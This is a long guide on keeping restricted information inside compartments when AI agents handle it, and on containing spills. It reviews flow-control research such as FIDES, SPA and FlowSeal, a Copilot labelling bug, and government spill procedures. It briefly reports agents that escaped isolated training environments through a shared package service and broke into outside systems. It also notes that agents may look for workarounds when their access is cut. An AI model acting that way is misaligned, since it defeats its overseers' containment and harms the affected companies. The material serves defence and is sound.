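The ban covers information that staff "input", but at turn 31 the agent fetched the memo itself. A company that copies the ban should extend it to whatever an agent can retrieve by itself. The notice also contains no instructions for cleaning an AI system after a spill. It refers agencies to the existing rules on safeguarding information, so a security officer who finds a secret document in an agent's memory has to adapt procedures written for other kinds of system.

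### The case against compartments

People with the power to restrict information can restrict too much. Congress responded with the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which became law in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The Obama administration's Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. It also encourages people who hold classified information to challenge its classification, and requires agencies to protect them from retribution. But people outside a compartment may not know that there is anything to challenge, so the annual review is a better safeguard for them.

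Restricting access too tightly creates an extra problem with agents, because an agent may write a confident answer from the files it can open, whereas an employee who cannot open a file at least knows that something is missing. Software can reduce this risk by showing the user a notice that the agent lacked access to some relevant material, unless the material's existence is itself secret.

The 9/11 Commission made the best-known criticism of excessive secrecy in its 2004 report. It described how agencies held separate information about the plot and did not combine it. CIA officers learned in March 2000 that one of the future hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but the agency did not add him to a watchlist until August 2001. The Commission criticised need-to-know because it assumes that somebody can tell in advance who will need the information.

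The intelligence agencies kept their compartments but made them easier to find. ODNI requires material in compartments to be "discoverable" unless the Director or principal deputy exempts it, so officers without access can learn that it exists and ask for it. The policy refers to a directive on discovery, which the Federation of American Scientists' list of public directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*, dates to January 2009. Discoverability works well for most restricted material but badly for the acquisition, because a search result naming the target company would reveal the secret.

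Keeping the memo from the sales staff can also do harm, because they may sign long contracts that the acquisition makes worthless. A warning about those contracts would save money but might reveal part of the plan. The owner can weigh those two harms and perhaps approve a vague warning. The agent made that choice by itself at turn 35, without the authority to make it or the knowledge to make it well.

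Compartments also take a lot of administration. A Pentagon special access file holds at least twelve kinds of record on each person, including those on foreign travel and security violations, and the person must confirm or replace their questionnaire every year. Agencies must consider at least quarterly whether each intelligence compartment should continue. Most of the personal checks have no equivalent for agents, and software can issue and cancel credentials with little effort. Owners must still spend time reviewing requests, however, and an owner who receives forty a day will probably stop reading them. Owners can avoid this by approving routine types of task in advance.

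Compartments protect least against records that are harmless individually but reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an agent finds several flight bookings to the target's home city, an invoice from a law firm that specialises in mergers, and a hiring freeze in one region. None of these records belongs to the Acquisition compartment, so the Bell-LaPadula rule would let the agent read them all and post the obvious conclusion to the sales channel. The Obama administration's order allows officials to classify such a combination, but somebody has to recognise it first. Limiting access to what the task requires helps more, because an agent answering a question about a renewal doesn't need travel bookings. The owner can also put the most revealing records into the compartment from the start, though travel and finance staff may then need admission to it to do their jobs.

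### How many compartments a company needs

A company should create a compartment only where disclosure to an otherwise trusted colleague would do serious harm. Each compartment should have a distinct list of readers that a named owner is willing to maintain. The acquisition and the personnel investigations qualify. The price lists don't, because an ordinary confidential level already keeps them within the company.

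If two bodies of information have the same readers, they belong in one compartment. A financing plan for the acquisition, open to the same nine people, would not need its own. If the lists differ by only a few names, the owners should ask whether admitting those extra people would do more harm than running two compartments. When the answer is unclear, they have good reason to merge, because somebody has to check that each agent has the right combination of access, and the number of possible combinations rises from 16 with four compartments to 1,024 with ten.

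Each compartment should also have an end date. For the acquisition, that could be the day the company announces the deal, when the owner either closes the compartment or explains in writing why some of its contents still need protection.

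## Tracking compartments inside an agent's context

Some agents need restricted files to do their work, so a company can't block every agent from them. Suppose one of the nine people with access to the acquisition memo has an assistant that is also allowed to read it. In the morning, the assistant uses the memo to check a financing plan. In the afternoon, in the same session, the user asks it to write to the 60 sales staff about contract renewals. The assistant has permission to open the memo and to post to the sales channel, so an access list allows both steps, and the memo's content can end up in the post.

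A fixed Bell-LaPadula label would block even harmless posts to the sales staff, so software can instead adjust the label during the session according to what the agent has read. This form of information-flow control adds work and blocks some harmless actions, so a company should first ask whether simpler protections would be enough.

### Whether access limits and a careful model are enough

A narrower service account would have been enough for the sales agent, but the assistant in the financing example needs the memo. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares access control to a gate because it doesn't control where a file's contents go once access is granted.

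The position paper objects to leaving that decision to the model because instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, and a model may interpret them differently from one run to the next. A check outside the model applies the same rule every time. The paper accepts that better models and model-based filters can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model require engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness.

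*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well instructions work when somebody is trying to get around them. In the simulations, an agent held sensitive records about one person while another person tried to obtain them. The agent had instructions to check identities and get consent before disclosing anything. When the outsider presented the request as joint work on a shared document, the agent disclosed 52.2% of the sensitive items. It also completed only 44.7% of harmless tasks. With looser instructions, it disclosed fewer of the sensitive items (31.8%) and completed more of the harmless tasks (75.9%).

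These agents ran on models that are now old, and the outsider was deliberately deceiving them, so the percentages don't show how often current agents leak secrets by accident. But in the CI-Work tests, agents also told colleagues too much when nobody was trying to trick them. For a secret as damaging as the acquisition, the model's judgement is useful as an extra protection but too weak to rely on alone.

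Labels don't replace access limits either. If the service account can open the memo, the memo's text still enters the agent's context and logs at turn 31, and flow control only limits where the text goes next.

### How FIDES follows the memo

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks labels while an agent works. The researchers built it mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. FIDES therefore tracks whether information comes from a trusted source (integrity) as well as who may read it (confidentiality).

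For confidentiality, a label can simply be the set of people allowed to read something. FIDES then works in four steps:

1. A tool returns a result, and the software around the tool attaches a label. The label can cover the whole result or a single field, such as the body of an email.
2. The software combines this label with the label of everything already in the context.
3. Whatever the model writes next takes the combined label.
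4. Before a tool call runs, a policy engine outside the model compares the label with the people who would receive the information. If any of them is missing from the reader set, the call does not run.

Combining reader sets means taking their intersection, because only someone allowed to read every source may read a text that could draw on all of them:

readers(context) = readers(item 1) ∩ readers(item 2) ∩ … ∩ readers(item n)

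A message may go out only if recipients ⊆ readers(context), that is, if every recipient is in the set.

Suppose everything the sales agent read before turn 31 was open only to the 60 sales staff. The memo is open to nine people, none of whom are in sales.

| Turn | What the agent does | Result under the reader-set rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Works with customer records | It may write to any of the 60 sales staff |
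| 31 | Reads the memo | The sets share no members, so nobody may receive what it writes |
| 33 | Saves a summary to memory | The software refuses, or stores the summary with the empty reader set attached |
| 35 | Tries to post the briefing to the sales channel | The software refuses |
| 36–40 | Tries to answer the salesperson | The software refuses, if it checks replies |

The condition in the last row is important because FIDES does not check replies to the user by default. Costa and colleagues treat these replies as harmless, which is reasonable if users may see everything their agents can open. Here, the default would let the salesperson get the memo's contents by asking for them. Costa and colleagues note that the same check can cover replies, and a company with compartments should turn on that option.

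The table also shows why reader sets must be accurate. The nine are presumably allowed to see ordinary customer records, even if nobody has put them on the sales team's list. If the records' label covered the whole company, the intersection after turn 31 would be the nine, and the agent could still write to the acquisition team. Software can often infer a label from existing information, such as a file's permissions or an email's sender and recipients, but it will copy any mistakes in that information.

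FIDES also doesn't prevent an observer from inferring secrets from the agent's choice of actions, because its guarantee covers only information that passes directly into a message or file. If the agent reads the memo and then cancels a planning meeting about one region, the cancellation may reveal something about the memo even though it contains none of the memo's text. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid almost every visible action after an agent had read a secret.

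### Label creep

The refusal at turn 35 is correct, but most of those at turns 36 to 40 probably aren't. If the salesperson asks for a delivery date, the answer needs nothing from the memo, but the software blocks it because the memo is in the agent's context. This is label creep, in which restrictions build up as the agent reads more labelled material and last for the rest of the session. It can also happen gradually. After reading ten documents with slightly different sets of permitted readers, an agent may be able to write to only two people, even though no single document was especially secret.

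In one experiment, Shim and colleagues set FlowSeal, their own flow-control system, to block every message to a recipient who had no prior approval. The owners of the information never answered requests for permission. These confidentiality rules alone kept the agent from completing any of its harmless tasks, which asked only for things like general advice.

Costa and colleagues found a similar effect, mostly from integrity rules. They compared three agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The baseline agent had no flow control, the second applied labels to its whole context, and the third used FIDES, which can keep restricted or untrusted text out of the context. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed with the model GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

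| Type of task | No flow control | Labels on the whole context | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Both agents with flow control stopped every real attack in the benchmark. Travel was an exception to the general pattern because the rules allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text. Labels therefore had little effect on task completion there, but GPT-4o struggled with the extra mechanisms in FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so some of the loss in task completion should shrink as models improve.

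### Keeping restricted text out of the main context

FIDES reduces label creep by hiding content behind references. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context, the software stores it elsewhere and shows the model only a name for it. At turn 31, the sales agent would receive a reference to the memo instead of its text, so the context's label would stay the same and the agent could go on answering sales questions. If the agent tried to post the memo by using the reference, the software would check the memo's own label and block the post.

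This also helps the company if an outside provider hosts the model, because the provider receives the reference instead of the memo. The software's store still holds a copy, but the full text no longer leaves the company with every turn.

References work well for tasks the agent can complete without reading the text, such as forwarding a file to a lawyer. They don't help when the next step depends on the content. The agent can then ask to see the hidden text, but reading it gives the context the stricter label and starts the label creep.

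A separate model with no tools can sometimes read the hidden document instead. It receives the document and a question, and puts its answer behind another reference with the same restrictions. An assistant could get a summary of the memo this way and send it to the acquisition team without reading the memo or the summary, provided the team is allowed to see everything else in the assistant's context.

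Costa and colleagues also allow the separate model to give a very short answer, such as yes or no, which a policy may then release to the main agent. They reason that such an answer has little room for hidden instructions or stolen data. This is convincing for hidden instructions but weaker for secrets, because the answer to "Is the company about to buy a competitor?" may be the whole secret. Short answers also add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities, which is enough to pick one company out of a very long list. The owner should therefore approve particular questions rather than yes-or-no answers in general.

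The tests provide little evidence of how well any of this works for compartments. In the AgentDojo experiments, FIDES hid text only when its source was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The benchmark also didn't include the option of forcing very short answers.

A simpler approach is to use a fresh context for each compartment. In the financing example, the assistant would write to the sales staff in a new session. The user has to repeat any background that session needs, and any summary or saved note from the morning must keep its restrictions. This approach works best when the tasks can be cleanly separated, as they can here. An agent that has to combine restricted and ordinary material in one answer will still need labels.

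### Planning before reading

Another way to avoid creep is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe a system in which the model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with only six kinds of step, such as calling a tool, choosing between two branches or showing something to the user. Because the language is simple, software can trace every label through the plan in advance. If the plan would send information to the wrong place, SPA rejects the whole plan. Otherwise, it carries out the plan exactly as written, and the planning model never sees the results.

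SPA also keeps the label attached when a plan saves a result for later requests, so a summary like the one from turn 33 would still be restricted if the agent retrieved it a week later. Later planning uses only a description of the saved item. If a reply to the user contains something forbidden, SPA removes that item and delivers the rest, so the salesperson would get a partial answer instead of none.

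SPA also covers the indirect route that FIDES leaves open. If a plan includes the step "if the memo mentions this region, cancel the meeting", every step in that branch takes on the memo's label, and the check applies to the cancellation too.

A check made in advance can't depend on which document a tool will return, which is a disadvantage for compartments. SPA gives each tool one minimum label for its results. A general file-reading tool would need the label of the most restricted file it could open, so even a price list would be labelled as an acquisition secret. To avoid this, a company would have to provide separate tools for each compartment.

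On AgentDojo, switching on flow control reduced SPA's task success from 53.0% to 29.0%. SPA carried out about 37% of plans, compared with 81% when flow control was off, and rejected about 53%. In a version of the benchmark that spread each task over several requests, success fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

According to Girrens and Wang, the rejections happened mainly because of integrity checks, which stop a plan from passing untrusted information to a tool that requires trusted input. For example, the account number on a supplier's invoice comes from outside the company, so the check rejects the payment even if the invoice is genuine. Girrens and Wang don't report how many plans failed on confidentiality grounds. A company that wanted only to keep the memo among nine people could drop the integrity checks and might have far fewer plans rejected, but it would lose some protection against attackers.

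The benefit was also small in this test. Attacks succeeded in only 0.4% of runs without flow control, because planning in advance already kept hidden instructions away from the planner. The experiments used one small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so larger models may complete more tasks.

### Letting the owner approve a release

Sometimes restricted information should go to someone new, such as when the acquisition's owner approves a warning to the sales staff. Security researchers call this kind of authorised release "declassification", even when no government classification is involved.

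It is hard to keep approval requests rare enough that people read them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that labels can help. Using the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every action with significant effects required about 48 approvals in the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Labels let the software skip the request whenever an action followed the rules, which cut the number to about 32 without reducing the share of tasks completed. With FIDES, the number fell to about 19.

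Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the agent about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. When it needs to read untrusted text, it can ask a person to vouch for the text once, so an emailed list of ten jobs takes one request instead of ten. It has no such shortcut for confidential information, because whether a release is appropriate depends on what is released and to whom. That is the right choice for the memo, because a blanket approval would remove the protection for the rest of the session.

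However, Prudentia's rule has a serious gap for accidental spills. It lets information leave if every recipient is allowed to read it or if the agent made the decision using only trusted sources. The second condition assumes that a disclosure is probably intentional if no attacker influenced it. The acquisition memo is a genuine internal document, so Prudentia would probably count it as trusted. The post at turn 35 could then go out even though none of the 60 recipients is allowed to read the memo. A company worried about its own agents' mistakes has to check the recipients every time, and it should expect more requests for approval than Kolluri and colleagues measured.

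They also assumed that a person would approve every request in a successful task, so the experiment did not measure how carefully people read the requests. Many agents show approval requests to their user, but the salesperson is not allowed to approve the release of the memo or even see the draft, so the request has to go to the owner, with the exact text and the list of recipients.

FlowSeal keeps a list of protected records and intercepts every outgoing message. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a second model compares the message with the protected records that the agent has read and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't receive the conversation, so a misleading story told to the agent doesn't reach it directly. The agent can ask the person whose information is at stake to release a blocked record.

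FlowSeal reduced leakage to 0.5% against the disguised request that had obtained 52.2% of sensitive items. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. In a smaller trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage from another kind of deceptive request was 34.7% under an earlier defence and zero under FlowSeal.

The second model is essential to these results. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that let everything through, leakage rose to 24.9%, and with a rule that blocked everything, the agent completed no harmless tasks. FlowSeal therefore still relies on a model's judgement, but it always consults that model and asks it a much narrower question. Its most common mistake is to miss paraphrased information, which is a weakness here because the briefing at turn 35 reworded the memo.

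Approval worked less well. In a test where the owner was willing to consent, only 32.7% of the authorised information reached the recipient, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. A company that installs such a system should check whether legitimate requests get through, because staff who can't get information released may bypass it.

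### Which sources an answer really used

Nobody can yet say reliably which parts of its context a model used for a given answer, and each of these remedies works around that problem. In an ordinary program, software can follow a number from one variable to the next. A language model processes its whole context together, so the safe assumption is that every answer may contain something from every source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem and describes the result as label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label.

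The position paper suggests three directions for research. One would replace all-or-nothing labels with an estimate of how much information an answer carries about each source. Another would remove or alter a source and measure how the model's behaviour changes. The third would study the model's internal workings to find out how it produced the answer.

Removing a source to test whether an answer depends on it can give misleading results. Suppose the context contains both the memo and an earlier summary of it. Removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, because the model can get the same fact from the other, so a test that removes them one at a time would wrongly clear both. An answer can also depend on the memo through what it leaves out. If the agent drops one customer from a list of renewals because of the acquisition, the list depends on the memo even though no sentence in it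 comes from the memo.

Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that avoids some of these difficulties. Software looks for the messages that influenced a response, then has the model write the response again from those messages alone. The new version needs only those messages' labels because the other material was not in the context. If the sales agent could write an equally good briefing without the memo, the company could post that version. The method takes extra computation, and it can't help when the useful part of the briefing came from the memo.

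A context is one long stream of text, so software also has to decide which stretches of it share a label. Whole messages and tool results are practical units, but a single email may contain both a public price and a private comment. Labelling the whole email as private restricts the price unnecessarily, while labelling each sentence separately requires a person or another model to judge what it reveals.

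### Labels without enforcement

The product enclawed, a hardened version of the agent platform OpenClaw, already has compartments. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes Bell-LaPadula labels with an added field for restrictions on release. A company can choose from five ready-made sets of levels, including ones for healthcare and finance, or define its own. The acquisition memo could have the level "confidential" and its own compartment.

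enclawed has two modes, and the difference between them is easy to overlook. The default mode is meant to stay compatible with OpenClaw. It records labels and gives warnings, but lets through many things that the strict mode would block. An administrator has to select the strict mode when the software starts. A company could install enclawed, label its files correctly and still have an agent that does little more than report its own violations.

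Metere's company publishes enclawed and sells a related commercial product. All 356 of the software's tests pass. They cover attacks such as forged signatures, altered logs and forbidden network connections, but they don't check whether a label follows the memo's text through a model's context. Metere doesn't report how many ordinary tasks an agent can complete in the strict mode. The software doesn't establish who is using it, so the company deploying it has to connect its own login system before it can rely on a reader's clearance.

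In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, summarised emails labelled confidential. Microsoft confirmed the fault, according to Willing (2026) in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*. In a notice quoted by Windows Central, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot had summarised the messages even though they were labelled and the customer had set up a data loss prevention policy, which should have enforced the labels.

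The cause was a coding error. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* explains that companies could use administrative controls to keep the AI away from sensitive material, but the software did not apply them in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug was discovered on 21 January 2026 and did not affect inboxes. But sent messages often quote the messages they answer, so Copilot could probably read some incoming mail too.

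According to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft later said that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact" and that it had fixed the fault worldwide. The claim about access controls is plausible, because Copilot was summarising mail from the user's own folders and need not have shown anyone another person's messages. The data protection policies were intact only in the sense that the settings still existed. Confidential emails had reached a system that the customer had excluded, which makes this a spill even if no unauthorised person read them.

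A check can also miss a route that nobody thought to cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI was training and evaluating agents in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found that they could all write to a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with one another and reach the internet, then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If agents from two compartments share a service like that, labels won't keep their information apart unless the software checks what the agents write there.

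A company can test for both kinds of failure before an agent handles real secrets. It can put a harmless document with a restricted label in every folder, mailbox and shared service the agent can reach, then ask the agent to summarise each document and send the summary to someone outside the reader set. Asking Copilot to summarise a labelled email in the Drafts folder would have revealed its fault.

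## Declaring and containing a spill

Containment means stopping further spread and access before cleanup starts. An agent can take its next turn within seconds, whereas a misdirected email stays where it is until a person forwards it. Other agents may also already be using what the agent wrote. The person in charge therefore has to act on a suspicion, often hours after the agent made its mistake.

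### How people notice a spill

GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, counts 815 security violations that were open at some point in the 2025 fiscal year at US government contractors that handle classified information. The contractors reported most of these violations themselves. Nearly 60% were data spills, according to ExecutiveGov. About 70% of the violations had been closed by September 2025.

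In the running example, the first sign may be a salesperson asking one of the nine about a plan they shouldn't know about. Other signs include an unfamiliar account in the memo's access record, a detail from the memo in another agent's answer, and contact from an outsider, such as Glow's message to the manufacturer.

People tend to notice a spill late because the agent works faster than they read. It can get from turn 31 to turn 40 in a few minutes, while the sales staff may not open the briefing until after lunch. The briefing has no markings and looks like ordinary work. By the time somebody asks about it, the session has ended, and the urgent problem is the memory entry that later sessions can load.

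The company could shorten this delay by alerting the memo's owner whenever a software account opens it, except for agents the owner has approved. In the example, the alert would have gone out at turn 31, before the agent saved or posted anything. The alert should identify the file by number, because the title may name the target company.

Staff also need to know what to do with a suspicious message. STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2025), a copy of a Pentagon inspection checklist, has inspectors ask randomly chosen employees about this. The checklist requires anyone who finds unprotected classified material to take custody of it if possible and report it immediately. Taking custody makes sense for a folder left on a desk, but a salesperson who takes a screenshot to secure a chat message creates another copy. The salesperson should instead note the channel and the time, and call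 the security officer.

### What the official procedures require

The US government had no national policy on spills until the Committee on National Security Systems issued its *National Policy on Classified Information Spillage* in 2006. Instruction 1001 put that policy into practice in 2008 and still appears to be in force. The Pentagon checklist, dated December 2025, cites both documents. However, the instruction relies on an executive order that the Obama administration replaced in 2009.

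The Committee on National Security Systems sets out the first response in this order:

1. Staff immediately notify the information owner, the manager responsible for the system's security, the local security manager and the incident response centre.
2. They make a quick preliminary inquiry into whether there has been a loss, a possible compromise or an unauthorised disclosure.
3. If the inquiry points to a spill, they contain it, keeping operations going and considering what evidence to preserve.
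4. A team that includes the owner, security staff and the response centre begins a formal inquiry, with law enforcement where appropriate, and works through a set list of questions.

Containment starts earlier under the DoD manual. In the edition reprinted in the Department of the Air Force's *Information Security Program* (2022), technical staff isolate affected machines and backups as soon as they receive a report, if they can, while security and IT staff check whether the spill is real. This approach suits agents better, because an agent could send several more messages during even a short inquiry. Pausing an agent over a false alarm loses some work, so the pause should be easy to reverse, or staff will hesitate to report their suspicions.

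The manual also puts security staff in overall charge, with IT staff providing the technical knowledge. A company should do the same, because the engineers who run an agent are usually under pressure to get it working again. The Air Force edition reproduces the manual's 2020 text. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the Pentagon's official list, shows that the manual changed again in January 2025, so anyone bound by it should use the newer version.

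The federal control IR-9, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *IR-09 Information Spillage Response*, also requires an organisation to assign responsibility for spills, raise the alarm through a channel not involved in the spill, and look for other systems the material may have reached. Texas A&M-CC assigns this responsibility to its chief information security and privacy officer and names two outside offices that must receive an alert.

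For an agent spill, the separate channel has to be one that no agent reads. If the sales agents can search email and support tickets as well as chat, an alert sent by any of these could end up in an agent's context, so a phone call is safest.

Under Instruction 1001, an agency doesn't have to sanitise affected systems until they leave its control, unless the owner decides otherwise. In the meantime, it must isolate the spill and prevent unauthorised access. Waiting gives investigators time to work before cleaning destroys evidence, but it doesn't help with copies held by an outside model provider, which have already left the company's control.

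### The first hour with an agent

These procedures deal mainly with systems that store or transmit information, so a company has to adapt them for software that also acts on it. The adaptation below is inferred from how agents work rather than from records of companies using it to handle agent spills.

1. Phone the owner and the security officer. Give the session's identifier and the time, but not the content.
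2. Suspend the agent, along with any other agents it started, and take a snapshot of its state.
3. Revoke its credentials, including any temporary ones already issued.
4. Stop memory writes, compaction and scheduled jobs, and block access to memory entries the agent has already saved.
5. Hide its posts and prevent other agents from reading anything it wrote after opening the document.
6. Stop the automatic deletion of logs, and restrict who can open them.
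7. Ask the owner to confirm that the material is restricted and to judge whether unauthorised people may have seen it.
8. Appoint the formal team and tell the legal department, because notification deadlines may apply.

Several people can work on these steps at once. An engineer who isn't one of the nine can do most of the technical work using message numbers and times, without reading the memo. The DoD manual requires technical staff to have clearance for the spilled information, so if an engineer has to see the text, the owner should first admit them to the compartment.

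### Suspending the agent or killing it

Killing the agent is quick and normally erases its context, but that context may be the best evidence of what the agent read and did. Ending the session can also create another copy of the spilled data, because some agent software saves a summary or transcript when a session ends.

Suspending the agent avoids both problems. The software stops sending requests to the model and carrying out tool calls, but leaves the agent's state in place. An engineer can then copy the context, plans, memory and unfinished tool calls. The cached computation isn't worth saving, since software can rebuild it from the text.

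The main drawback of a snapshot is that it is another copy of the memo, so it should go into storage that only the nine and the responders approved by the owner can open. The engineer also has to make sure the agent won't resume when a timer runs out or a user sends another message. If the agent is still sending material out and the suspend control doesn't work, the engineer should kill it.

It is better to suspend the agent before revoking its credentials. An agent that suddenly loses access may look for a workaround, as the coding assistant did when it couldn't find its configuration file. But if nobody can suspend the agent within a few minutes, the company should revoke its access immediately.

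After its access is revoked, an agent can still repeat what is in its context to the user. If it shares a service account, cutting off that account may also stop unrelated software, so an agent with its own identity is much easier to contain.

### One session or the whole fleet

Suspending only the session that caused the spill interrupts the least work. This is enough if the agent saved nothing, posted nothing that other agents can read, and made a mistake that other agents are unlikely to repeat. The sales agent had already written to a memory that other sessions use, so suspending only its session would leave the summary available to them.

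Suspending every agent is safest when responders don't know how far the material has spread, or when all the agents share the fault. Stopping one agent would have made little difference at the software vendor where many had saved the same screenshot workaround.

A full suspension can be disruptive. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a month, spread evenly over 22 eight-hour working days, starts about 57 an hour, so a four-hour suspension would stop or delay around 230. Some agents might be halfway through a payment or a software update. Staff with a deadline might paste customer records into a public chatbot instead, causing a second spill.

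As a middle option, the company can suspend only the agents that share the affected memory, account or saved instructions. This is the best default for the acquisition memo. Agents that can search the sales channel but haven't opened the briefing can continue once an administrator has hidden it. Any session that has already retrieved the briefing or the memory entry has to stop. If the engineers can't identify the connected agents within about fifteen minutes, they should suspend the whole fleet and release groups as they clear them.

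Instruction 1001 gives several factors for deciding how much to keep running, including the information's level and category, operational necessity and "perishability", or how soon the information will lose its sensitivity. Suspending every agent for long would gain little if the company plans to announce the acquisition that evening, but losing an afternoon's work is easier to justify if the announcement is three months away.

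An optional addition to IR-9 requires procedures that let affected staff continue their work during a clean-up. For the sales team, that could mean looking up contracts by hand or using a new agent with an empty memory and access only to customer records.

### Memory, posts and logs

Making the agent's memory read-only stops new entries, but other sessions can still load the summary from turn 33, so an administrator has to block access to that entry too. Compaction must stop because it replaces the original text with a summary, which destroys evidence and creates a derived copy. Scheduled jobs can make more copies overnight by indexing the briefing, backing up the memory or exporting transcripts for training. The company should exclude only the affected data from backups, since stopping all backups would put unrelated work at risk.

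Until the formal team has traced the material, it is safest to assume that everything the session wrote from turn 31 onwards may contain some of it. This will block some harmless answers, but checking each one would take time and show the material to more people.

The administrator should hide the briefing quickly, but first save a restricted copy and the record of who has opened it, because some chat services lose that record when a message is removed. Hiding the post won't recall phone notifications or erase what people remember, and it may draw attention to the message, but leaving it up would give more of the 60 people in the channel a chance to read it.

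A notice to the channel can say that a message went to the wrong group and ask people not to forward it or give it to an AI assistant. It shouldn't mention an acquisition. DISA advises officials not to confirm or deny the validity of classified information that has appeared in the media. If a salesperson asks whether the briefing is true, the reply can likewise neither confirm nor deny it.

Logs are evidence of the spill, but they may also contain the full memo. The company should stop their deletion and allow only the responders to access them. Commercial advice in *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) also includes preserving evidence in the first response when a company's data has gone into a public AI app.

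Asking the model provider to keep its records longer would preserve evidence but prolong the exposure. If the company's own logs contain every request in full, the company has little reason to ask. Otherwise, it can give the provider the session's identifier and request a hold on that session's records for a fixed period.

Under the DoD manual, all affected media count as classified at the level of the spilled information until staff have cleaned them and checked the result. This rule works well for snapshots and logs, but applying it to the whole sales channel would lock out the 60 people who work there. A company should therefore restrict individual messages where its software allows.

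### Mistakes that spread the material further

Several natural reactions make an agent spill worse. Each leaves signs that the security officer can look for.

| Mistake | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting the spilled text into a ticket | Everyone with access to the ticket can read it, and the system may email it to them | A search finds the memo's wording in the ticket system, with a date after the report |
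| Asking another agent to investigate with the memo in its context | The second agent, its logs and its model provider now hold the memo | The file server records a new software account opening the memo, or the memo appears in a second session's log |
| Telling the agent to forget | The memo stays in the context, and the agent may save a note about what it must forget | The next request to the model still contains the memo, or a new memory entry mentions it |
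| Deleting the session, post or logs | Nobody can establish what the agent read or who received it | The file server's record has no matching session, or the logs have a gap |

An agent can help investigate if it gets only identifiers and times. For example, it could list every session that loaded a particular memory entry without reading the entry. If the investigation requires a model to read the spilled text, the owner should approve a separate agent that has no long-term memory and cannot send messages outside the response team.

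An agent told to forget spilled data will probably reply that it has, and the person who told it may believe that the problem is solved. The reply is not evidence that the data is gone, so responders should check whether the data still appears in the text of the next model request.

### A spill that stayed online for almost two years

A spill can also remain open because officials believe someone else has dealt with it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) describes a case at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction. In November 2016, a contractor's employee wrote a monthly status report and, despite concerns among the staff, sent it to at least two colleagues. One of them forwarded it to another employee, who forwarded it again. The agency recognised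 the problem only when the contractor delivered the report.

Classified information had reached an unclassified commercial cloud, the contractor's internal network and webmail. The agency began an investigation on 28 November and reported in December that the spill had been contained and remediated. But it didn't verify the contractor's clean-up. It also relied on the contractor to inform the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees classified information held by contractors. The contractor didn't, and DCSA learned of the spill only in October 2018, during the audit. The information had remained unprotected on the cloud and the webmail server for almost two years.

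A company can easily repeat this failure with an agent, because one team may run the agent, another the chat service and an outside supplier the model. The security officer should list every place the material may have reached and make one person responsible for closing each. A second person should then try to retrieve the material from it using an ordinary account. The officer should also record who notified each outside party and when, instead of assuming that a supplier or another department has done it.

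Notifying outsiders of a spill can create a risk by drawing their attention to the sensitive data. The Inspector General's report cites DCSA guidance that contractors should not notify uncleared companies, at least in some circumstances. A model provider may similarly not know that one of its millions of stored requests contains an acquisition plan, so the company reporting the spill should identify the request without describing its contents.

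### The example hour by hour

Suppose the sales agent reads the memo at 10:12 on a Tuesday.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:12–10:19 | The agent reads the memo, saves the summary, posts the briefing and finishes the session. |
| 13:40 | A salesperson asks the finance director, one of the nine, whether the planned purchase is the reason to avoid long contracts. The director neither confirms nor denies it and phones the security officer. |
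| 13:45 | The officer declares a suspected spill, phones the acquisition's owner, and opens a ticket containing only a case number. |
| 13:50 | An engineer suspends three running sessions that share the sales agent's memory, takes snapshots, and blocks the memory. |
| 14:00 | The chat administrator saves the briefing and its reading record to restricted storage, then hides the post. The record shows that 41 of the 60 have opened it. |
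| 14:10 | The engineer revokes the service account's credentials. An invoicing program that used the same account stops working and gets a separate, narrower account. |
| 14:20 | Administrators stop log deletion, restrict the logs, and remove the affected data from that night's indexing, backup and export jobs. |
| 14:45 | The owner compares the briefing with the memo and confirms that it reveals part of the plan. The officer treats the spill as an actual disclosure. |
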